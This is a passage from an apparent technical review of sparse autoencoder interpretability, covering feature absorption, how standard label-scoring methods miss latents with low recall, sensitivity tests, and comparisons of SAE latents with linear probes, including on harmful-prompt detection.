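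The decoder directions fit the same explanation. Peng and colleagues expressed the directions in the smaller SAEs as combinations of those in the largest. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 of the "ab" direction plus 0.36 of the "a" direction, and the latents for "ap" and "as" contain similar amounts of "a". In the smallest SAE, the "a" latent includes small amounts of all four children, up to 0.11 for "as". The same family thus shows something like hedging in the smallest SAE, absorption in the one with 2,048 latents, and mostly separate latents in the largest.

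The k-sparse probing test might count the middle case as splitting because a two-letter prefix covers so many words. Peng and colleagues also call it splitting. Under either name, someone who relies only on the latent labeled "starts with a" misses the same words.

Several other letters showed the same fall and recovery in the parent's F1 score. But the fall disappeared when Peng and colleagues trained the smaller SAEs with k = 128 to match the largest ones. They conclude that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with the first-letter experiments on L0 but weakens the claim about width. The parent's recovery in the main experiment coincided with a fourfold increase in k. Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller SAEs but did not lower it in the largest ones, so the experiment can't show whether the parent would have returned in an SAE with 131,072 latents and k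 still at 32.

The angles between sibling latents are an indirect measure of how much of the parent's direction they still contain at the largest size. Among the latents selected for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine between two decoder directions was 0.144 at 32,768 latents and 0.008 at 131,072. If two siblings each have a cosine of s with the parent's direction and share nothing else, their cosine with each other is s². The medians then correspond to s = 0.38, close to the 0.36 in the "ab" latent, and s = 0.09, so the siblings have lost most of the shared direction. But most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma had cosines of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so a median this small doesn't rule out absorption of that kind.

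The recall figures count each word once, however common it is, and the widest SAE's "a" latent still misses 5% of "ab" words. Common words such as "about" are more likely than "abacus" to have their own latent, so the words it still misses could mostly be ones that appear often in real text. Peng and colleagues also suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next. So far, their evidence that parents return comes from embeddings of whole texts, while the evidence that wider dictionaries absorb more comes from individual tokens in language models.

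### Weekdays, countries and animals

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* returns to language models and extends the first-letter benchmark to ten concept families: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Its examples come from the Pile, a large collection of text, so "Tuesday" appears in ordinary sentences instead of the fixed template used in the first-letter task.

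The benchmark reports mean absorption and full absorption for each task. Mean absorption is an average fraction like SAEBench's, so it also rises when a main latent fires and others only add to it. Full absorption counts missed cases directly, as the share in which every main latent is below a threshold while another latent supplies a substantial part of the direction.

The main comparison used SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, an L0 of 120 and 300 million tokens of training text. Mean family absorption, averaged over three training runs, was high in all three of the existing designs:

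| Design | Mean family absorption | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 18.0 points |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 1.4 points |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 46.4% | 3.6 points |

First-letter absorption was lower in the same comparison. One of the three designs had a mean of 25.3%, a little over half of the lowest figure for concept families. The gap was smaller for full absorption, which was 29.6% on concept families in one design and 21.4% on first letters in BatchTopK, the best of the three on that task. The 29.6% figure has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so we can't safely conclude that main latents miss concepts more often than letters, but there is no sign that the problem is limited to spelling.

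A mean absorption of 50% doesn't imply that a weekday latent misses half of all weekdays. Mean and full absorption can differ widely. On first letters, a published SAE for Mistral-7B, a larger language model, had a mean absorption of 66.1% but a full absorption of 17.0%. Dvořák's first-letter rates for Gemma Scope are much lower, which suggests that absorption levels also depend heavily on the SAE. A comparison between letters and concepts is therefore informative only when it uses the same SAEs and the same measure for both.

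Another result suggests that the latents that detect a family are partly specific to its members. For each family, the researchers selected up to six latents that best detected the family as a whole and trained a linear classifier to predict which member was present from their values. For BatchTopK, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time on average. Latents that responded only to "weekday" would contain little information about which weekday it was. This is only indirect evidence, because a latent can fire on every weekday and still take a different value on each.

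The paper's theory could explain these results without absorption. It treats many concepts as multi-dimensional, such as months and weekdays, which form circles. If fewer latents can fire for a concept than it has dimensions, the number of latents needed to represent it grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For example, if only one latent can fire at a time on a full circle, each latent reconstructs points to within 10% of the radius only over an arc of about 11.5 degrees. Covering the circle takes 32 latents, although two dimensions are enough to describe it.

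In this situation, a dictionary may have a latent for each stretch of the ring but may never have had a good latent for the whole family. The published Mistral SAE fits this description, since 12 separate latents contribute most to its representation of months. A main latent for "month" would then miss cases because no single direction represents months well, whereas in the first-letter case the parent's direction exists and another latent supplies it. The two causes can also occur together. The family scores can't distinguish the two causes because they measure contributions along one direction, and none of the family results include the pair of ablations that identified the cause for "short".

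### Hierarchies inferred from latents that fire together

Lists of members exist for weekdays and species but not for most concepts in an SAE's dictionary. Researchers can instead find hierarchies by searching the latents for pairs in which a narrow latent fires almost only when a broader one does. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 of these parent-child pairs in their largest Gemini SAE. Some form chains, such as food to potatoes to hash browns and music to jazz to John Coltrane.

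In each of these pairs, the parent's latent usually fires when the child's does, so a wide SAE can evidently represent many hierarchies without full absorption. But the pairs don't show how often absorption occurs, because the search excludes pairs in which it is frequent. Peng and colleagues kept a pair only if they could be confident that the parent fired on at least 70% of the texts that activated the child. If a "cheese" latent never fired on texts about cheddar because a "cheddar" latent had absorbed it, the search would not have linked the two. The parent in a pair that was kept can still miss up to 30% of the child's texts.

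The same difficulty affects some apparently strong evidence against absorption. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on training checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, to follow how features develop. In Pythia-160M they identified 51 latents that appeared early and persisted, and built a graph around them of links from broader latents to narrower ones. To test for absorption, they classified the 916 links in this core graph as "taxonomic" or "predictive", and 99.6% were predictive. They describe these links as non-absorbed.

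The classification depends on the eight tokens that activate each latent most strongly. For latents A and B, the overlap is:

overlap = (number of tokens in both top-eight lists) / 8

Stecher and colleagues count a link as taxonomic if its two lists share at least four tokens, an overlap of 0.5 or more. The average overlap was 0.056, or less than half a token per pair. Of the links outside the core graph, 95.2% were predictive. Removing the 50 most common tokens hardly changed the result for the core graph.

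This measure would miss even a perfect hierarchy. Suppose a "dog" latent fires equally strongly on 100 equally common breeds, including labradors. Its top eight examples would contain 0.08 labradors on average, while those of a "labrador" latent would all be labradors. The overlap would be close to zero, so the measure would classify the link as predictive even though every labrador is a dog. Absorption would lower the overlap further, because a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors can't have any among its top examples. The measure would therefore put an absorbed pair in the category Stecher and colleagues call non-absorbed.

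The links pose two more problems. Stecher and colleagues link two latents only if the narrower one fires mostly on tokens where the broader one also fires, so a fully absorbed pair has no link to classify. They also define links as connecting latents at different layers, although one worked example includes some within a single layer. Absorption happens within a single SAE, where one latent can make another redundant in reconstructing the same vector. Latents at different layers belong to different SAEs, so one can't make the other redundant.

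Absorption could also arise when the link between two features is only predictive. In the proof, a child is any feature that never occurs without its parent, whatever the two mean. If a latent for legal boilerplate fired only where a latent for formal prose did, training would favor absorption just as it does for labradors and dogs.

The study gives reason for caution about inferring hierarchies from firing patterns. One broad latent responds to words that open a sentence, such as "Although", "Despite" and "If". Stecher and colleagues traced 15 of its direct descendants and a few further ones, and judged that only three of the broader descendants were real specialisations of it. Others had top tokens with no evident connection to sentence openings, such as "younger" and "videos". This may be partly due to the quality of the SAEs, which were trained on at most about 256,000 tokens, far fewer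 than those of Chanin and colleagues. But broad latents also fire on so many tokens that these can include all the tokens of a narrower latent for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Fixing the families in advance, as the WordNet test in *HiPACE* did, avoids this problem. But that test compared decoder directions, so it could only suggest which latents might fail to fire. Measuring those failures requires an independent list of members and a record of whether the parent's latent fires on each one, as in the counts for words starting with "a" and the full-absorption scores for concept families.

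## Why standard label scoring does not reveal the gap

Peng and colleagues could count the "ab" words that the latent for "a" missed because they had listed those words before looking at any latent. The usual way of scoring a label starts from the texts on which the latent fires, not from such a list. If a latent misses half the instances of its concept, its label can still get a nearly perfect score, because the test texts rarely include the missed instances.

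### Where each method gets its texts

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the oldest method, simulation, for the neurons of GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a label.
2. A simulator, also a language model, receives the label and a set of test texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
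3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations across all the tokens.

The test set contains the texts that most strongly activate the neuron, along with random texts. Anthropic has applied the same kind of scoring to SAE latents.

Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that a latent is inactive almost everywhere, so whether it fires matters more than how strongly. In detection, a language model judge reads the label and a whole excerpt, then decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the label.

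Paulo and colleagues also describe two methods that need less compute and compare activating with non-activating excerpts. Surprisal scoring checks whether the label makes the activating excerpts easier for a language model to predict. Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and checks whether the activating excerpts rank highest.

Intervention scoring ignores when the latent fires. It changes the latent's value while the language model writes a continuation, and measures how much more likely the label becomes in the judge's view:

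score = average of [log p(label | text with the change) − log p(label | text without it)]

Anthropic's two tests use no written label. In the sort test, from *Circuits Updates* (2024), the judge studies the examples that most strongly activate each of two latents, then decides which latent a further example is more likely to activate. In the contrastive test, a language model writes a pair of sentences for each of about a hundred concepts, such as apples or sarcasm. The two sentences are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept. When a latent fires on only one sentence of a pair, the judge studies examples of that latent and predicts which sentence activated it.

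| Method | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Texts with the strongest activations | Random texts, and the silent tokens in every text |
| Detection | Excerpts on which the latent fires | Excerpts on which it is silent, usually random |
| Fuzzing | Activating excerpts with the firing tokens marked | Silent excerpts with arbitrary tokens marked |
| Intervention | None | None |
| Sort test | A text that activates one of two latents | None |
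| Contrastive test | The sentence on which the latent fires | The matching sentence, on which it is silent |

Detection and fuzzing are in everyday use in 2026. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined delphi, the open-source software that grew out of work by Paulo and colleagues, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Neuronpedia has fuzzing results from as late as March 2026. SAEBench scores labels by detection, and researchers still include simulation when they compare scoring methods. There is less evidence that intervention scoring or Anthropic's two tests are currently used.

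### The argument from sampling

Four premises lead to the conclusion that these scores say little about missed cases:

1. The label comes from texts on which the latent fires.
2. The positives in the test come from the same source.
3. The negatives are mostly random, so few of them contain an instance that the latent missed.
4. A missed instance that does appear counts as one error and looks like a mistake by the judge.

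If all four hold, a high score is good evidence of the latent's precision but much weaker evidence of its recall.

Paulo and colleagues, however, state that detection measures both the precision and the recall of a label because it includes non-activating excerpts. They are right in principle, because if the judge finds an S word in a non-activating excerpt and answers "yes", the test has found the kind of case that absorption produces. Whether this happens often enough to matter depends on the premises.

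Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. They found that using only the strongest examples gave concise labels that missed part of the latent's range, while sampling evenly from all activation levels sometimes gave labels that were too broad. Wider sampling can include words on which a partially absorbed latent fires weakly, but those words also fit the label, so they are not evidence that it needs an exception. Under full absorption, the latent does not fire on the absorbed word at all, so the word appears in an activating excerpt only if another word there activates the latent.

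Human raters who rely on activating texts can miss the gap too. In Anthropic's blind comparison of SAE designs, raters read each latent's strongest examples and samples from several lower activation ranges. They gave the top mark for consistency to latents with a clear pattern and no deviating examples. A "starts with S" latent that never fires on "short" could earn that mark.

The premise fails for labels that describe a latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Intervention scoring suits such labels, but it can't detect absorption. In the toy models, the main latent's decoder still adds the plain parent direction after absorption, so raising the latent's value should affect the output as it did before.

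Simulation, detection and fuzzing all take their positive examples from texts on which the latent fires, and sometimes they reuse the examples that the label was written from. Chen found that delphi resets its random seed between drawing the labelling examples and drawing the test examples, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent had already been used to write its label. Only the contrastive test uses sentences written without reference to the latent.

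SAEBench gives the judge 14 text windows per latent: two with the strongest activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. If none of the random windows activates the latent, a judge that answers "no" every time is right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. A judge can score higher only by recognising some of the four positives, which again tests precision.

Harder negatives would weaken this premise. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes a proposal by Ma and colleagues to use negatives that resemble the concept in meaning. For a weekday latent that misses Tuesdays, the non-activating texts closest in meaning to "weekday" would include many about Tuesday. The judge would answer "yes" to them, and the score would drop. But the drop would naturally suggest that the label is too broad, and a developer who narrowed it in response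 would hide the fault in the latent.

McCann's remedy, designed for cases where many latents share one label, takes negatives from texts on which a similar latent fires and the labelled one doesn't. Such texts could reveal absorption, but McCann's similarity measure tends to rank absorbing latents low. It divides the number of texts that activate both latents by the number that activate either, so it can't exceed the narrower latent's frequency divided by the broader one's. A latent for "short" fires on far fewer texts than one for "starts with S", so it would rank low even without absorption, which reduces the overlap further.

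The contrastive test is the most likely to include a missed instance. Anthropic designed it for a closely related problem, such as a "flower" latent that fires on a description of one flower but not another. Suppose a "fruit" latent does not fire on apples because an "apple" latent fires on them instead, and the two sentences for the concept "apples" mention an apple and a pear. The "fruit" latent fires only on the pear. A judge who has studied the latent's examples has no reason to prefer either sentence and will be right about half the time, so the score falls.

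This works only if the list of concepts happens to include a missed one and the matching sentence stays within the broader concept. If the second sentence mentioned a sandwich instead, the latent would activate on neither sentence and the test would exclude the pair.

When a judge says that a label fits an excerpt on which the latent did not activate, the judge may have misread the excerpt, the label may be too broad, or the latent may have missed a case. A score averaged over many excerpts doesn't separate these causes, and judges make enough mistakes of their own to hide a few missed cases. In the Neuronpedia fuzzing results that Chen examined, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on positives and on negatives) was 0.838.

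Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *DECODE*, where they present a tool for diagnosing bad labels. They argue that when two latents split a concept along an arbitrary boundary, each seems to have a single clear meaning by itself, so scoring latents one at a time can't reveal the split. Their tool compares pairs of similar latents before it uses any label scores.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an older audit by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, suggests how much difference a stricter standard makes. It tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons activate on all texts about the concept in their GPT-4 label, and only on those. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. However, these rates include false activations as well as missed cases, and SAE latents may do better than single neurons.

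### Two worked cases

Whether the third premise holds depends on how common the concept is. The calculations below use assumed rates and 32-token excerpts. They also assume that tokens are independent and that the judge applies the label without mistakes.

**A common concept.** Suppose 8% of tokens start with S, and the main latent misses 5% of these because of absorption. It then fires on 7.6% of all tokens and misses 0.4%. In an excerpt on which the latent is silent, every token comes from the remaining 92.4%, so the chance that a given token is a missed S word is:

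0.004 / 0.924 ≈ 0.43%

The chance that a silent excerpt contains at least one missed S word is:

1 − (1 − 0.0043)³² ≈ 13%

The judge marks these excerpts "yes", and the test counts each "yes" as an error. The judge classifies all the positives and 87% of the negatives correctly, so its balanced accuracy is about 93.5%.

| S words that the latent misses | Silent excerpts with a missed S word | Balanced accuracy |
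|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 13.0% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 42.4% | 78.8% |

Severe absorption does lower the score for a concept this common, but 93.5% would normally pass as a very good result. A latent with perfect recall would get the same score if the judge wrongly answered "yes" to 13% of the negatives. The score is close to the latent's recall of 95% only by coincidence. With excerpts of 21 tokens, the length SAEBench uses, the balanced accuracy would be 95.6% at the same recall.

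Most of the missed words never appear in the negative excerpts. A missed S word can be in a negative excerpt only if the latent is also inactive on the other 31 tokens, which has a probability of 0.924³¹, or about 9%. The other 91% of missed words share an excerpt with an S word that activates the latent. The judge answers "yes" to those excerpts, which the test counts as correct.

Fuzzing works on individual tokens but doesn't solve this. In a positive example, the marked tokens are ones that activate the latent, so the judge doesn't assess an unmarked "short". In a negative example, a missed word can affect the score only if it happens to be marked. The negatives in Neuronpedia's GPT-2 results have 3.6 marks on average, so at the rates above, fewer than 2% would have a mark on a missed S word. Even then, the other marked words would usually not start with S, so the judge could reasonably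 answer "no".

Simulation penalises every missed token in the texts it uses, but the penalty is small. If the latent fires equally strongly on every S word it detects, a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of about 0.97 on random text instead of 1. GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160 on the 400 neurons that Chen sampled, so a loss of 0.03 would not be noticeable among its other errors.

**A rare concept.** Now suppose the concept covers 0.1% of tokens and the latent again misses 5% of its instances. One token in 20,000 is then a missed instance. A test with 50 silent excerpts contains 1,600 tokens, so the chance that it includes no missed instance is:

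(1 − 0.00005)¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

In those tests, the perfect judge scores 100%. If one excerpt does contain a missed instance, the judge is still right on 49 of the 50 negatives, and the balanced accuracy is 99%. Far worse absorption makes little difference:

| Instances that the latent misses | Tests with no missed instance | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 99.2% |

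A latent that misses half of its concept therefore scores 99.2% on average. The false-positive rate divides the missed instances by all the text where the latent is silent, which is nearly all text, while recall depends on what fraction of the concept's instances are missed. When the concept is rare, the false-positive rate stays close to zero whatever the recall is.

Many latents activate even more rarely. Paulo and colleagues say that activating excerpts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each latent. If such a latent missed as many excerpts as it detected, fewer than one in 200 tests with 50 random negatives would include a missed excerpt.

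Real tokens aren't independent, but the dependence probably makes missed instances harder to find. Words for the same subject cluster together, so a text that mentions Tuesday often mentions Monday. If the weekday latent fires on Monday, the excerpt counts as a positive and the missed Tuesday isn't scored as an error. Clustering also concentrates the remaining missed instances in fewer excerpts, so a random sample is more likely to contain none.

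### Other influences on the score

Two studies from 2026 found that label scores depend heavily on factors unrelated to the label or the latent. In October, Chen showed that simple rules using neither the label nor the text can get high scores.

Neuronpedia's positive examples for GPT-2 are 17-token windows around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of them. The negative examples have marks elsewhere. Over 1,001 fuzzing results for 500 latents, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Using only the number of marks gave 0.969, because the negatives had more marks than the positives.

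Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the software had placed the marks on negatives purely at random, the ninth-token rule would have scored 0.880 and no longer been clearly ahead. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's published test sets list the five strongest texts for each neuron first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's simulator, which did not have access to the order, averaged 0.160. SAEBench shows its windows without marks, so rules based on marks can't work there.

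Chen did not find that judges use these shortcuts. On the 11 positives where the ninth token had no mark, three language-model judges each still answered "yes" to 9 or 10. Another scorer ranked 49 latents in a similar order on Neuronpedia's windows and on windows cut at random positions (rank correlation 0.73). The published rankings may therefore be sound, but a score of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that the label helped.

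Chen recommends reporting, next to every score, the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and checking that the labels' score collapses when they are shuffled. On the randomly cut windows, the same scorer reached 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. These checks show that a label carries information about when its latent fires. They don't make missed instances easier to find, because Chen's improved test set still has five activating windows and five random ones for each latent.

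The other study, from July, concerns repeatability. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored latents from two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. For each change they calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. They treat values below 0.50 as poor. Detection was the most stable of the four methods they tested, with these results:

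| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label hardly changes the ranking of latents, but drawing new examples from the same texts reorders it almost at random. The ten or twenty latents with the highest detection scores on one draw did not reliably overlap with the top latents on another. Some of the variation between collections of text may be real, since a latent can behave differently on web pages and on computer code, but that can't explain the variation between draws from the same texts. The SAE's design accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any method's scores.

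A slightly low score on one latent is a poor sign of absorption, because a new draw could easily change it by chance. Averaging over many draws would reduce this noise but not correct the sampling bias. If each draw leaves out most missed instances, the average will also be too high.

Van der Ben and colleagues also tested a method called purity, which comes closer to measuring recall. A judge rates how well natural texts fit the label, and the score depends on whether the texts that fit are also the ones that activate the latent most strongly. A text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent would lower the score. The sample is again a weakness, because the random draw of examples accounted for 67% of the variance in purity scores for one model and 62% for the other.

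### Label scores and absorption in SAEBench

If label scores picked up absorption, SAEs with more absorption should have lower label scores. Karvonen and colleagues measured both across more than 200 SAEs, and the two mostly moved the other way:

| Change in the SAE | Label score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| From 4,000 to 65,000 latents | Generally better in every design | Worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs |
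| From 16,000 to one million latents (Gemma Scope) | Better | Worse |
| Lower L0 | Often better | Worse |

A developer who chose the SAE with the best label score would therefore tend to choose a wide, sparse one, the kind most prone to absorption. Karvonen and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two scores, so these trends show the direction of the relationship but not its strength. The trend across widths is based on averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200.

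Absorption may contribute to the better label scores of wider dictionaries. A latent for a single word, such as "short", is among the easiest to label. A wider dictionary has more of these latents, and they raise the average label score even if some of them have absorbed part of a broader latent. The broader latent's own score drops little, because its remaining examples still fit its label.

The two scores also cover different latents, which limits the comparison. SAEBench calculates the label score from a sample of 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes, while its absorption test covers only the main latents for first letters and any latents that replace them. Label scores could fall for the first-letter latents while rising across the rest of the dictionary, and the fall would barely affect the average. Testing the relationship directly would require both scores for the same main latents.

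Another SAEBench experiment gives a separate reason not to use label scores to measure how well latents match the model's features. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on two versions of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with initial random weights. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The random model had learned no concepts from text, yet its latents fired in patterns that a language model could describe and predict.

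## Tests that look for the missed instances

Measuring what a latent misses requires collecting instances of the concept first, then checking whether the latent fires on them. For first letters and prefixes, researchers could identify the instances by spelling. For a concept such as neuroscience or harmful intent, someone has to decide which texts count, and the available tests differ mainly in how that decision is made.

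### Filtering real text for a concept

Anthropic published an early test of this kind in July 2024, as preliminary work. Its researchers had trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and picked out four latents as showcases, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They had already checked that the concept was usually present when each latent fired. They now measured how often the latent fired when the concept was present:

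1. They took 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, or about 20 million tokens in total.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each snippet along with a short description of the concept and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10.
3. They ran each snippet through the model within a longer context of 2,048 tokens, and counted the latent as detecting the concept if it fired anywhere in the snippet.

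The judge only has to recognise the concept in existing text. Anthropic's researchers preferred this to having a model write examples, because the model may leave out kinds of instances that nobody thought of. Different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, and the researchers' spot checks supported those ratings.

The snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge too rarely to test its latent. The other three latents mostly did not fire, even on snippets that Claude rated as highly relevant. For example, the brain-science latent did not fire on any token of a passage rated 10 about axon growth in the central nervous system, and the tourist latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat rated 9.

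The researchers then counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 activated each latent in the dictionary. The showcase latents ranked in the top 0.1 to 10% by this count, well below the most sensitive ones. But the most sensitive latents were not obviously better detectors. For brain sciences, the top latent seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and for transit, the researchers could not interpret the top latent at all. Only tourist attractions had a latent that fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but it responded to the history of such attractions and missed some lower-rated snippets.

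This work came two months before the first version of *A is for Absorption* and did not test for absorption. The researchers found another latent that fires close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent does not, and they suggest that a family of latents may together represent a broad topic. This pattern could be feature splitting or absorption. They also could not account for every clear instance with latents they understood, so the dictionary may lack latents for part of what the model represents.

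### Generating texts without a label

When a test starts from a label, a bad label can look like a fault in the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example in which the fault was in Neuronpedia's label, which was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent at all, while texts written from a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

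Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving the label out. Their test has four steps:

1. Search two million tokens of text for places where the latent fires, and cut out each activating token with ten tokens on either side. Keep 15 of these examples, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation.
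2. Show them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the examples share and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Record the share of texts on which the latent fires. This is its sensitivity.

In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think this happened because such labels are sometimes too general.

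They first applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with one million latents and an L0 of 107. Of 10,000 latents sampled, they kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to provide 15 examples and still fired on at least 90% of the shortened ones. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some latents with excellent label scores did not:

| Latents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label score of at least 0.9 | 1,347 | 100% |
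| … and sensitivity of 0.5 or lower | 82 | 6.1% |
| … and sensitivity of 0.2 or lower | 23 | 1.7% |

With only ten texts per latent, some low scores must be due to chance. But if every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.86, roughly the average for SAEs of this size, and the texts were independent, only about ten of the 1,347 latents would score 0.5 or lower by chance, and almost none would score 0.2 or lower.

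Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the label score (0.24) and hardly at all with how often the latent fired. The weak correlation with label scores is consistent with the argument that they mostly measure precision. Noise in the label scores also lowers the correlation. When Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low label scores, many looked interpretable.

Poor generated texts could also have caused the low scores. To check, human annotators compared 102 texts with examples that activated the same latent, without knowing where each text came from. All the latents had label scores of at least 0.9.

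| Text shown | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this latent, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real text that activated the latent | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The annotators judged only one of the 62 silent texts to be unrelated. This is good evidence that the latents miss texts people would expect them to detect, although the sample is small and at least one author helped annotate it. The result doesn't show that the texts contain the property the latent tracks. That property could be a subtle grammatical pattern that all 15 examples share and that both the generator and the annotators overlooked.

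Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Tian and colleagues tested 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with L0 values from about 20 to 200:

| Latents in the SAE | Average sensitivity | Sampled latents excluded as unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 51% |
| One million | 0.85 to 0.87 | 79% |

At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when the researchers corrected for differences in how often latents fire, and when they changed the cutoff for excluding latents. The cutoff matters because the test excludes far more latents from the wide SAEs. Another 112 SAEs, from SAEBench, covered seven designs and two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity in all seven designs, including the nested Matryoshka design, whose developers intended it to avoid the problems of scaling.

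The first-letter experiments showed the same trends for absorption, so absorption could be part of the cause. Tian and colleagues do not establish the cause. They describe absorption as one special case of poor sensitivity and do not check whether another latent supplies the missing direction on the texts where the tested latent fails to activate. Latents in wider dictionaries may also track narrower properties, which are harder for a generator to reproduce.

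The test is also likely to overlook mild absorption. The generator imitates texts on which the latent fired, so nothing prompts it to write "short" if the latent never fires on that word. Even if each of its ten texts contained one randomly chosen S word, a latent that missed 5% of S words would still fire on all ten texts about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out missed instances, though a low score is strong evidence of them.

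### Single latents compared with probes

Another test for missed instances uses the latent as a detector on labelled data and compares it with a linear probe trained for the same task. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUC makes missed instances look less serious than recall does. Suppose a latent has a recall of r and never fires on a negative example. The positives it detects all rank above the negatives. The ones it misses have a value of zero, like the negatives, and each tie counts as half:

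AUC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

A latent that misses a tenth of all instances can therefore have an AUC of 0.95.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a place is in Italy. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on those values. They compared this classifier with five standard methods trained on the model's activations.

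Their main test measured whether adding SAE classifiers would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new data. They chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding this option slightly lowered the average AUC. It also brought no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Overall, the SAE classifiers beat the standard ones on only 2.2% of the datasets.

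In one of their examples, a latent misses a whole category of cases. Latent 122774, from an SAE with 131,000 latents, is labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. If the latent never fired on a negative example, these AUCs would correspond to recalls of 98% and 28%. The researchers also tested translations of the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one.

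In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of the same kinds of detectors on a task closer to safety monitoring, recognising prompts with harmful intent. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, some with added jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's refusals). They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

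| Detector | Training prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse than the probe | Worse than the probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Almost perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap.

The gap remains in 2026. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench's classification tasks, but only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. SAEs trained outside language show the same kind of gap. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted one property of a physics model's output with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for that property.

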